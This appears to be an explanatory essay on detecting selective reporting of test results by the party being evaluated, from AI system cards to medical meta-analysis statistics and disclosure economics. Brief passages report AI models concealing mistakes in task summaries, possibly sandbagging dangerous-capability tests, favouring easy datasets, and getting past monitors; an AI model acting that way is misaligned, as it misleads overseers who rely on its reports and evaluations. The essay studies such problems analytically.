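# Detecting selective reporting of evaluation results by the party being evaluated

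## What selective reporting is and what can reveal it

Much of what the public knows about a product's performance comes from its maker. A drug company runs trials of its own drug, and an AI developer runs most of the tests of its own model and reports them in a document called a system card. The evaluated party is the person, organisation or AI system whose product or performance is being tested. Selective reporting is when this party publishes some results and not others because of what the results show. A withheld result is one that the party has but does not publish.

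Most of the vocabulary for selective reporting comes from medicine. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes publication bias, where whole studies are never published, from selective nonreporting, where a study is published without some of the outcomes it measured. It also describes a subtler case, in which researchers analyse the same question in several ways and publish one of the answers. Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence, defines publication bias as occurring when the nature and direction of a finding affect whether it is published, so a missing result is not enough to establish bias.

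### Forms of selective reporting in AI

The crudest form of selective reporting is to withhold all of a test's results. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a safety report. According to Fortune's *xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report*, Dan Hendrycks, an xAI safety adviser, told critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no details of the results.

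A developer can also run one test several times, or test several versions of a model, and publish only the highest score, which is called best-of-N reporting. For example, if five runs of a coding test score 81, 83, 84, 84 and 88%, the developer might report only the 88%. This can decide which model ranks higher, because two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models (*evalci*, 2026).

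The party being evaluated may instead choose which metric to report, or which subset of the tests. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) compares programs that search for drug molecules and finds that the winner depends on whether the mean or the median is reported. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan noted that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o showed results for only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but had no way to tell.

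Developers can also choose the test conditions. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, with a prompt that made the model reason step by step. The competing models were tested without that prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% under their conditions. This counts as selective reporting if OpenAI chose the prompt after seeing both scores. Chan thinks OpenAI probably highlighted the higher score because it looked better, but the two scores alone do not show when or why the company made its choice.

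Finally, a company can omit results after an outside evaluator has done the testing. For example, a company with the right to edit the evaluator's report can delete the paragraph on a failed safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies, and all 12 scored 0% on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, though this isn't evidence that any of them has deleted findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an arrangement that has a similar effect without any deletion, in which evaluators announce the purpose and dates of a review but publish none of its findings.

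The party that selects can be an AI system. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an experiment on "AI scientist" systems, which run experiments and write them up by themselves. The researchers gave each system 20 datasets of known difficulty, asked it to pick four for testing its own method, and checked whether it favoured the easy ones. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a cruder case, in which some of its models had added instructions to their task summaries to conceal mistakes, according to Anews' *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* (2026).

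### Neighbouring problems, and intent

In a pure case of selective reporting, every published number is true. This distinguishes it from fabrication, which Chan considers rare among AI developers. It also differs from training a model on the test questions, which inflates the model's scores, so even a full list of its results would be misleading.

"Sandbagging", where a model underperforms on purpose, is also distinct from selective reporting. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, summarises a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic warned that a model might temporarily lower its performance in a test of dangerous capabilities, on human instruction or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release. A developer could publish every result from such a model and still give a false picture. But a developer that tested the model once at full effort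 and once below it, and published only the weaker result, would be reporting selectively.

Finding that a party left something out does not establish why it did so. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that AI developers may omit examples from chemical and biological tests because the examples could reveal security-relevant information. Contracts can also require confidentiality, and sometimes a test was broken, for example by a bug in the scoring program. Other reasons are less defensible. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to weak safeguards, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have a general incentive to present their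 systems favorably.

Leaving out results for a legitimate reason can still make the rest unrepresentative. If a developer withholds biological test results for security reasons, but only when the scores are alarming, outsiders see only the reassuring scores, even if the security argument is sound. Excluding tests because they were broken can also skew the results, because people look harder for bugs in tests that went badly.

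### Why the published results can mislead without error

To explain the difficulty, Page and colleagues describe a fictional city that votes on banning cheers at its football stadium. The ban wins narrowly. Journalists then discover that officials withheld the voting forms of 10% of the electorate, all from an area that overwhelmingly opposed the ban, and a recount reverses the result.

Suppose the officials count 90,000 of 100,000 votes, and the ban wins by 46,000 to 44,000. The missing votes split 2,000 for and 8,000 against, so the ban would have failed in a full count, by 48,000 to 52,000. If the officials had instead lost 10,000 votes at random, the remaining votes would have split about 43,200 to 46,800, and the ban would still have failed. The partial count gives the wrong result because which votes went missing depended on how people voted. A reader of published test results is like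 someone who sees only the 90,000 counted votes.

Test scores vary by chance, which gives a selective reporter different results to choose from. The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from its true value by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of an AI test as a random draw from a much larger supply of possible questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, a share *s* of correct answers on *n* unrelated questions has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a score of 84% on 164 questions, the length of the coding test HumanEval, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or nearly 6 points. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be half a point. Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.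 On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the simple formula gives.

Some of this luck remains when the questions stay the same, because most AI models answer with some randomness. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). A developer that reruns a fixed test on an unchanged model can therefore get quite different scores, and the more times it runs the test, the further the best score tends to be above the average.

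A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation holds, usually including the assumption that the product has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at or below 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the assumptions also include that nobody picked the result for publication because its p-value was small. If somebody did, the p-value can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly.

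Take a company whose product does nothing. It runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. One test comes out unremarkable with probability 0.95, and all 20 do so with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36. The chance that at least one looks significant is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. Jafari and Ansari-Pour (2018), in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, make the same calculation and put the figure for 100 tests above 99%. Madan (2016), in *Multiple statistical tests*, offers a twenty-sided die as the picture: a given number is unlikely on one roll and likely to turn up somewhere in twenty. If the company publishes the lucky test and keeps back the other 19, its readers believe that they are looking at a 5% event.

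A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 would have to reach 0.25%. But readers can apply it only if they know that there were 20, which is exactly what the company has not told them. (The 64% also depends on independence. Tests that share questions tend to succeed and fail together, and the chance of at least one lucky success is then usually lower.)

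Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Even a good product fails some tests. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that one will reach significance and the other won't. Honest reporting of modest-sized tests should therefore include some failures, and a long unbroken run of successes from such tests is suspicious in itself.

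In safety testing, the evaluated party often wants the tester to find nothing, so low statistical power works in its favour. Chan criticises OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon for this reason. OpenAI treated five parts of the task as separate tests, made the threshold for significance five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the parts belonged to one task and that their combined improvement was significant. Correcting for multiple tests guards against a false success when someone runs 20 tests of a useless product, but in a safety test it can help produce an all-clear.

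Methods for catching omissions also make errors. Their false alarm rate is how often they flag an omission where there is none, and their power is how often they catch a real one. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* works through 1,000 drug tests in which 100 drugs have a real effect. The same arithmetic applies to 1,000 companies of which 100 withhold results. A method with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate flags 80 of the companies that withhold results and 45 of the 900 that don't, so 36% of the companies it flags have withheld nothing.

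### Three ways to show an omission

An outsider who suspects a gap needs more than the published results: a complete record of the tests, a model of what honest results would look like, or a new measurement.

A complete record lists every evaluation the party ran, published or not. It is more useful if it was made before anyone knew the results. Page and colleagues recommend that reviewers work from studies identified that early, for instance through a public register, because they can then count what is missing. Few such lists exist in AI. OpenAI called its six cases of September 2026 an initial set of disclosures, not a comprehensive account, so outsiders can't tell what share of the known cases they represent. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors and guardrails,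 with most of the results not public. The Axios report relies on unnamed sources, and their rough total cannot replace a list.

A list of a developer's products is not enough to reveal selective reporting. The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* covers a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them and no safety disclosure at all for 813. The companies may have tested those 813 models privately or not at all, and they withheld results only if they tested them.

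Without a record, an investigator can ask what an honest set of results would contain and look for departures from it. Sometimes subject knowledge is enough. *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* reproduces criteria from Cochrane's 2011 guidance, which count it as a sign of high risk when a study omits a key outcome it would be expected to report. Page and colleagues give the example of a trial on shoulder disorders that does not mention pain. Other investigators build a statistical model, as the tests for missing studies do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the general capability of AI models from benchmarks that developers are thought to optimise for, and again from benchmarks that they are not. Inflated or hand-picked scores should make the first estimate higher. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of either practice,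 but this does not show that developers report everything, since a test with little power would often give the same result even if they did not.

The weak point of this approach is the model, as *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) illustrates. The paper addresses a worry that authors leave out computing costs when the costs are high. It tested whether authors gave cost figures more often when the AI method performed better, using 1,122 comparisons between an AI method and the method it would replace, and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.814). But the test uses performance as a stand-in for cost, so it would miss authors who hid high costs equally often after good and bad performance. The paper acknowledges that other reporting biases may remain.

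The remaining option is to measure again. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) examines methods for choosing which input variables a machine-learning model should use. It finds that papers introducing a new method nearly always report that it beats its rivals, while comparisons by independent researchers give more mixed results. Chan found something similar with Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic had compared Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023. Opus scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo, which Microsoft researchers measured later, on more than half of the benchmarks for which both models had scores.

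Who pays for the new measurement also matters. The testing company Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments of AI models itself and keeps editorial control. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* (2026) also mentions 12 safety tests that Gray Swan developed jointly with Nvidia, whose models it assesses. Even a re-run that scores well below the published result doesn't show whether the developer had also seen a lower score or had run the test once and been lucky.

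## Statistical tests for missing results, from 1959 to the 2020s

In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling found that 97.3% of the papers using significance tests in four leading psychology journals rejected the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. That rate is implausibly high, because even if every psychologist had been testing a true idea with 80% power, only about 80% of the tests would have come out significant.

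The pattern lasted for decades. In *Publication Decisions Revisited*, Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam (1995) examined 11 major journals and found that 95.6% of psychology papers with significance tests rejected the null hypothesis, as did 85.4% of those in medicine. As a result, false positives make up a larger share of published results than of the tests investigators run.

A count like Sterling's can show that a body of research is selective, but not which results are missing or who withheld them. Scargle (1999), in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, lists 14 steps between starting a study and using it in a review, including writing the paper, submitting it and getting it past an editor. People make decisions at each step, and an unwelcome result can be lost at any of them. When a company tests its own product, it controls most of these steps.

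### The file drawer and the fail-safe number

In *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal described an extreme case in which journals contain the 5% of studies that reached significance by luck, and researchers' file drawers contain the other 95%. He could not count the filed studies, so he asked how many it would take to overturn a published finding. This number became known as fail-safe N.

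To calculate it, a reviewer turns each of the *k* published results into a z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If there is no effect, the sum of *k* independent z-scores has a standard deviation of √*k*. Dividing the sum by √*k* therefore gives one z-score for the whole set, and in a one-sided test this is significant above 1.645. Rosenthal then imagined adding *N* unpublished studies whose z-scores average zero. They leave the sum unchanged but raise the divisor to √(*k* + *N*). The combined score drops to 1.645 when

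*N* = (Σ*z*)² / 2.706 − *k*,

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. Ten published studies with a z-score of 2 each have a sum of 20, so *N* is 400/2.706 − 10, or about 138. Rosenthal suggested that a finding was safe if *N* exceeded 5*k* + 10. That is 60 in this case, so the finding passes easily.

Rosenthal's formula wrongly assumes that the unpublished studies average zero. If the most positive results were published, the rest should average below zero. Scargle gives the example of 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist. The 50 with the highest z-scores are published and average 2.06, while the other 950 average −0.11. Their totals, about +103 and −103, cancel out. It therefore takes 19 unpublished studies for each published one to cancel the published result, but Rosenthal's formula gives 78. In the example with ten studies, ten unpublished studies with z-scores of −2 would cancel the effect,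 whereas the formula gives 138.

Critics objected early to the assumption that hidden studies average zero effect. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin had reviewed 345 studies of how one person's expectations influence another's behaviour, and they calculated that it would take 65,000 hidden studies to cancel the effect. Heene (2010), in *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research*, quotes a 1978 reply by Elashoff, who pointed out that 345 would be enough if the hidden studies could have negative results. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (2008) recounts that Darlington also objected to the assumption, as did Thomas later, without knowing of Darlington's argument.

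Fail-safe N also ignores any evidence of bias in the published data, as Begg noted in a handbook chapter that Heene quotes. It depends only on the number of studies and the strength of their combined result, so a set of results that shows signs of bias can get the same number as one that doesn't. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014) point out in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* that it does not estimate how large the effect would be if the missing studies were included.

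Statisticians turned against fail-safe N, but many researchers kept using it. Heene found 520 meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several studies) that used it between 1979 and 2008, and the number was growing roughly exponentially. Fragkos and colleagues cite two reviews of how researchers check for publication bias. Fail-safe N was the second most common method in both, at 22% in psychology and 30% in ecology. Researchers who use fail-safe N usually get the convenient result that their finding is safe, and Scargle suspected that some of them had little inclination to look for errors in the method.

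### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

The most common method in both reviews was the funnel plot, which education researchers and psychologists began using in the 1980s. Each study is a dot whose horizontal position shows the estimated effect and whose height shows the estimate's precision, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter more widely by chance than large ones, so a complete set of results should look like an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, there is a gap in one of the bottom corners.

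Suppose a product truly raises scores by 2 points. A large test with a standard error of 0.5 points needs an estimate of about 1 point to be significant, which it will get 98% of the time. A small test with a standard error of 2 points needs an estimate of 3.9 points, which it will get about 17% of the time. If the company publishes only significant results, the published large tests will show an average improvement of 2.0 points and the published small tests 5.0 points.

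In 1997 Matthias Egger and colleagues proposed a test for this pattern. It fits a line through the results,

estimate = *b* + *a* × standard error,

and gives more weight to precise studies. If study size and estimated effect are unrelated, *a* should be close to zero. In the example above *a* is about 2, because each extra point of standard error goes with about 2 extra points of apparent improvement. The test measures the relation between size and effect, and it reveals withheld results only if nothing else could have produced that relation.

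A funnel plot can be lopsided for many reasons even if every trial was published. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues list several in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*. Small medical trials often enrol high-risk patients, who may benefit more from a treatment. Large trials sometimes deliver the treatment less thoroughly. Small trials also tend to be less rigorous, which can exaggerate the effect.

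The trials of magnesium for heart attacks show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. A meta-analysis of small trials found that magnesium saved lives, but a very large later trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. The funnel plot is clearly lopsided, and two statistical tests confirm it. But many of the small trials that favoured magnesium were not statistically significant, so publishing only significant results can't fully explain the pattern. Sterne and colleagues think flaws in the small trials are a plausible cause. Another is that ordinary care had improved by the time of ISIS-4, for example because more patients were taking aspirin.

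Reviewers can make a funnel plot more informative by drawing lines that mark where results become significant. A gap among the nonsignificant results is consistent with selective publication. If significant, favourable results are missing instead, the cause is probably something else.

A funnel plot can also look normal when results are missing. Cochrane describes a case where the treatment has no effect and researchers publish any significant result, whether it shows benefit or harm. The missing studies are then in the middle of the funnel, and the two sides still match.

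Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, has a more basic objection, which is that the funnel plot assumes the size of a study is unrelated to the size of the effect it measures. Researchers who expect a small effect have good reason to plan a large study. If their expectations are roughly right, small studies will show bigger effects even when no results are hidden. He also thinks it is a bad question to ask whether a set of studies suffers from publication bias, because nobody publishes all their null findings, so the answer is always yes. The question makes more sense for a single company, which may have published all its results.

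Some analysts also use the funnel to correct the estimated effect. One approach extends the fitted line to a standard error of zero, as if to a study of unlimited size. In the example with the 2-point product, this gives about 1 point, half the true effect, because selection doesn't produce a straight line. Another approach, "trim and fill", removes the small studies that make the plot lopsided and estimates the centre from the rest. It then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each. The number of invented studies is the estimate of how many are missing. Cochrane cautions that this method depends on the strong assumption that the complete funnel would be symmetrical.

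### Selection models

A selection model describes the publication process directly. Larry Hedges and Jack Vevea developed much of the method in the 1980s and 1990s. It has two parts. One is a distribution *f*(*z*) of the results that all the studies would produce, and the other is a function *w*(*z*) for the chance that a result of size *z* is published. The published results should then follow a distribution proportional to

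*w*(*z*) × *f*(*z*).

The analyst finds the *f* and *w* that best fit the published results. In the simplest model, *w* has one value for significant results and a lower value for all others.

If 55 studies are published, 45 of them significant, and each had 60% power, there should be 40 nonsignificant results for every 60 significant ones, or 30 for the 45 observed. Only 10 are published. If all the significant results were published, 20 nonsignificant results are missing, and each nonsignificant result had a one-in-three chance of being published. A real analysis has to estimate the power from the same published results, which makes the answer much less certain.

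*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) proposes two ways to estimate the chance of publication. One uses replication projects, in which researchers repeat a set of published studies and report every outcome. If the repeats are the same size as the originals and there was no selection, it shouldn't matter which study came first, so pairs with a significant original and a nonsignificant repeat should be as common as pairs with a nonsignificant original and a significant repeat. If there are 40 pairs of the first kind and 4 of the second, significant results were ten times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones.

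The other method compares studies of different precision within a meta-analysis. It needs no replications, but it depends on the assumption that precision is unrelated to the true effect, the same assumption Simonsohn criticizes in the funnel plot. Andrews and Kasy applied their methods to replication projects in economics and psychology, and to collections of studies on minimum wages and deworming programmes.

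A selection model gives a more useful answer than Egger's test because it estimates how strong the selection was and corrects the effect for it. But the analyst must specify what the complete results would look like and how people choose what to publish. Scargle thought the true selection function was unknowable because so many human decisions contribute to it, and he used such models only to explore what different kinds of selection would do.

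### The excess-significance test

John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed a simpler check in 2007. It asks whether a set of studies contains more successes than its power allows. The expected number of successes, *E*, is the sum of the studies' individual powers. If *O* of the *n* studies were significant, the test statistic is

(*O* − *E*)² / *E* + (*O* − *E*)² / (*n* − *E*),

which the analyst compares with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For a small set, it is better to calculate the exact probability.

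Suppose a company publishes ten studies of its product, each with 60% power, and all ten are significant. The expected number of successes is six. If the studies are independent and the company has published everything, the probability of ten successes is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 1 in 165. Either the company was very lucky or something is wrong with the assumptions, and the most obvious suspect is that there were other studies.

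The calculation depends heavily on the assumed power of 60%. If the product is better than the analyst thinks and the true power is 90%, ten successes out of ten have a probability of 35% and aren't suspicious. Analysts usually estimate power from the average effect in the published studies. When the company has withheld failures, this average is too high, and so is the estimated power. The successes then look less surprising than they should, and the test can miss the withheld failures.

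A run of successes can also have explanations other than unpublished studies. Researchers may have analysed each study in several ways and reported the analysis that gave a significant result, or stopped collecting data as soon as the result became significant. The excess-significance test can't distinguish these practices from a failure to publish unsuccessful studies.

### P-curve, z-curve and the caliper test

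In 2014 Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons published the p-curve, which uses only significant results. If only nonsignificant results are withheld, the set of significant ones is complete, and the distribution of their p-values contains information about the true effect.

When there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so half of the p-values below 0.05 should be below 0.025 and a fifth should be below 0.01. When there is an effect, small p-values are more common. With 60% power, about 81% of the significant p-values are below 0.025 and about 60% are below 0.01.

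To turn this into a test, the analyst divides each significant p-value by 0.05, which gives a number *q* that is evenly spread between 0 and 1 if there is no effect. The original version of the test then calculates

−2 × Σ ln *q*,

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of significant results. A large value means that small p-values are more common than chance would explain.

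The p-curve tests whether the published successes contain evidence of a real effect, even if the failures are missing. It does not detect the missing studies. Suppose a company publishes 20 significant results, of which 10 have p-values below 0.025 and 10 above. A company that ran 400 tests of a useless product and withheld the 380 failures would be expected to publish the same results. An excess of p-values just below 0.05 instead suggests p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it barely reaches significance.

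The method assumes that every significant result had the same chance of publication. If a company prefers to publish its most impressive successes, small p-values will be overrepresented and the product will look better than it is.

Jerry Brunner and Ulrich Schimmack developed the z-curve, which also starts from the significant results. It converts each p-value into a z-score and fits a mixture of distributions to the scores, which allows the studies to differ in power. A later version by František Bartoš and Schimmack uses the fitted mixture to estimate what share of all the tests, published or not, were significant. The analyst then compares that estimate with the share among the published tests.

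Suppose 90 of 100 published tests are significant, but the z-curve estimates that only 40% of all tests, published or not, were significant. If every significant result was published, the estimate implies 90/0.4 = 225 tests in total, of which 125 are missing. The z-curve therefore comes closer than the p-curve to measuring how much was withheld. But it infers the unpublished nonsignificant results from the distribution of the significant ones, so the estimate can be very imprecise.

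The caliper test looks only at results close to the threshold. Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra used it in 2008 on political science and sociology journals. In a two-sided test, a result is significant when its z-score exceeds 1.96. Nothing in nature makes a score of 2.0 much more common than one of 1.9, so a narrow band just above 1.96 should contain about as many results as an equally narrow band just below it. If there are 16 results above and 4 below, the probability of a split at least that uneven in the same direction is

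P(16 or more out of 20) ≈ 0.006,

when each result is equally likely to land on either side.

The caliper test needs no estimate of the true effect, and differences between studies matter little as long as the overall distribution is smooth near the threshold. (Economists have applied the same idea to pollution readings that bunch just below a legal limit.) But the test needs many results, because it discards those outside the band. It can't distinguish withholding a result of 1.9 from adjusting it to 2.0. It also can't detect a company that withholds only its clear failures and publishes its near misses.

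### How often the tests are wrong

Researchers seldom know how many studies are missing, so they usually evaluate these methods on simulated data, where they can delete results themselves. (One exception is a set of antidepressant trials, for which the files of the FDA, the US drug regulator, revealed what had been left out.)

The false alarm rate and power of the excess-significance test can be calculated directly in a simple case. Suppose a checker believes that ten published tests each have 60% power, and raises the alarm if at least nine succeeded. If no results are withheld, the probability of a false alarm is 4.6%. If the evaluated party withholds all its failures, all ten published results will be successes, so the checker will always raise the alarm.

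If the party withholds only half of its failures, it publishes 60 successes and 20 failures out of every 100 tests, so 75% of its published results are successes. A checker who raises the alarm at nine or more successes out of ten then has only a 24% chance of detecting the omission. With 40 published tests, the checker can raise the alarm at 30 or more successes, which gives a false alarm rate of 3.5% and a 58% chance of detecting the omission.

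The same calculation shows how an honest party can be accused. If a company publishes everything but its tests have 75% power, not the 60% the checker assumed, it also has a 24% chance of being flagged with ten tests and a 58% chance with 40. More data makes a wrong assumption more harmful because it makes the checker more confident that results are missing.

Real differences between studies cause a similar problem. Suppose 100 studies are all published. Half test a version of a treatment that has no effect, and half test a version whose true effect is twice the standard error. The average effect is one standard error, and a study of an effect that size has about a 17% chance of a significant success. A checker who applies the average to every study therefore expects 17 successes. But the ineffective version succeeds 2.5% of the time and the effective one 52% of the time, so there will be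 about 27. In about four out of five such sets of studies, the test would wrongly indicate that results were missing.

Simulations comparing many methods have produced discouraging results. In 2019 Frank Renkewitz and Melanie Keiner compared six tools for detecting publication bias, varying the size of the true effect, how much it differed between studies, the number of studies and the strength of the bias. No tool was consistently best, and all did poorly when the true effect differed between studies. Renkewitz and Keiner concluded that bias in many psychology meta-analyses would go undetected whichever tool the analyst used.

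Evan Carter and colleagues published a larger comparison in the same year, *Correcting for Bias in Psychology*. They looked at a different kind of error, where a method reports an effect that doesn't exist or misses one that does. Ordinary meta-analysis and trim and fill often reported nonexistent effects when the simulated literature was biased. The p-curve tended to overestimate effects when they varied between studies. Selection models did comparatively well, but no method was best under all conditions. Carter and colleagues recommend applying several methods and considering which should work under the conditions that seem most plausible. This makes it harder to prove an omission, because the analyst has to know a good deal about the missing results to choose the right method.

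Most real sets of studies are also small. Sterne and colleagues advise against testing a funnel plot with fewer than ten studies, and say the minimum can be much higher when the studies differ. They conclude that only a minority of meta-analyses qualify. With few studies, a test is less likely to detect real omissions, so a negative result is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, and a larger share of positive results will be false.

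The funnel plot in *The Role of the Amygdala in Facial Trustworthiness Processing*, a review of brain-imaging studies, looks lopsided. Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.086, and the review concluded that asymmetry could not be assumed. But the test's degrees of freedom imply that it used only 12 estimates, so it could easily have failed to detect missing results.

*Medication Adherence and its Predictors in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* combines studies from India on whether patients take their medicine. Egger's test was significant (p = 0.027), which the review attributes to likely publication bias. But the review also estimates that 97.3% of the variation between the results is due to something other than chance, and it acknowledges that such large differences can themselves make a funnel plot lopsided. The significant test is therefore weak evidence that anybody withheld a study.

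In 2023, partly because of these weaknesses, Page and colleagues published ROB-ME, a structured procedure that relies less on a single test. Reviewers use it to judge the risk that studies or individual results are missing from a meta-analysis because of what they showed. Cochrane has since added it to its handbook.

### Why a company's benchmark scores rarely qualify

An AI developer typically publishes a handful of benchmark scores for a new model. The announcement of GPT-4o covered six of the benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Six is fewer than the minimum of ten for a funnel plot, and very few for the excess-significance test. With 60% power, five successes out of five have a probability of 7.8%, so a checker who uses the 5% threshold could never flag a set of five results.

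The scores also measure different things, whereas a meta-analysis combines estimates of one effect, or at least of closely related effects. The difference between a score of 88% on a general knowledge test and 60% on a coding test, for example, is not evidence about whether results are missing. Egger's test and the simpler selection models are therefore of little use here.

Funnel plots are also harder to use with percentage scores. Sterne and colleagues advise against testing a funnel plot when all the standard errors are similar, as they often will be for benchmarks of similar length. When the standard errors differ, they are linked to the scores. On a coding test with 164 questions, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points for a model that scores 50% and 1.7 points for one that scores 95%. Higher scores therefore come with smaller standard errors even if the developer has withheld nothing.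 Odds ratios, a common measure in medicine, have a similar link with their standard errors, and Cochrane warns that this can cause false alarms in Egger's test.

The p-curve, the z-curve and the caliper test all rely on people treating results differently on either side of a threshold, such as a p-value of 0.05. Most benchmark scores have no natural threshold, so a score of 84% is a success or a failure only in comparison with something else.

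An analyst could create a threshold by counting how often the new model beats its main competitor. Suppose a developer publishes six benchmarks and its model wins on all six. If the model had a 60% chance of winning each comparison, and the comparisons were independent, the probability of six wins would be 4.7%. If the model is clearly better and has a 90% chance each time, the probability is 53%. The analyst can't simply assume the lower figure, because the developer's claim that its model is better is the point in dispute. The comparisons also aren't independent, since a model that is good at one reasoning test tends to be good at others, and this makes six wins more likely than the multiplication suggests.

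Best-of-N reporting is even harder to detect, because readers see only one score, which looks like any other. None of these methods can recover the unpublished scores from it. They would need many published scores from the same developer and good independent estimates of what those scores should have been.

The methods are more promising when many developers report on the same benchmark, or when a research field publishes hundreds of comparisons between new and old techniques. An analyst can then look for too many narrow wins or too few losses. A positive result would describe the field as a whole, much as Sterling's count described psychology, but would not identify which developers had withheld results. Andrews and Kasy's replication method would require independent re-runs of many published scores under the same conditions.

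These methods also work poorly for safety tests. They mostly test for missing null results, while in a safety test the missing results would be the alarming ones. The p-curve would discard all the reassuring results because they aren't statistically significant. An excess-significance test could be reversed to look for too few alarming results, but this would require an estimate of how often the tests should find a danger, which depends on how dangerous the model is. A safe model would usually produce ten reassuring results in a row, but a developer with a dangerous model could also publish ten by leaving out the alarming ones.

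## Whether silence counts as bad news: disclosure theory and experiments, 1981 to 2021

Statistical tests for missing results need many published results, and an AI developer usually publishes only a handful. In the early 1980s economists began to ask what a buyer can learn when a seller withholds a single fact it could easily state. Their first answer was that the buyer should assume the worst, and that sellers who foresee this will reveal everything.

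### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples. The seller cannot lie, but he can leave the box unlabelled or write something true and vague, such as "at least three apples".

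A buyer who sees an unlabelled box can reason that a seller with three apples would have said so and charged more. The same reasoning applies to any other number above zero, so the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. By the same logic, a label of "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven".

The argument can also be made in rounds. Suppose many companies have each tested a product, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody publishes, buyers value every product at the average, 0.5. Every company that scored above 0.5 then loses by staying silent, so they all publish. The remaining companies have an average score of 0.25, and buyers lower their valuation to match. Now the companies between 0.25 and 0.5 are better off publishing, which lowers the average score of the silent companies to 0.125. This continues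 until every company has published except any with the lowest possible score, which have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes the missing data is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports his most favourable data and withholds the rest. An AI developer is more like Milgrom's salesman than the apple seller, because it has many test scores and chooses which to announce.

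Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose facts about their products or only forbid them to lie. A ban on lying is enough if unravelling works.

### What the argument assumes

Silence counts as bad news only if the buyer knows that the seller has the information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's can tell when the salesman is withholding something. A reader of a system card often doesn't know whether the developer ran a particular test.

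Buyers must also be able to check what the seller discloses. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is hard to test. When quality is too hard to verify, Grossman suggests that a warranty can take the place of disclosure. Buyers may find it difficult to establish how well a car was built, but they can easily see whether it breaks down. A manufacturer who refuses to cover breakdowns gives them a reason to suspect the car.

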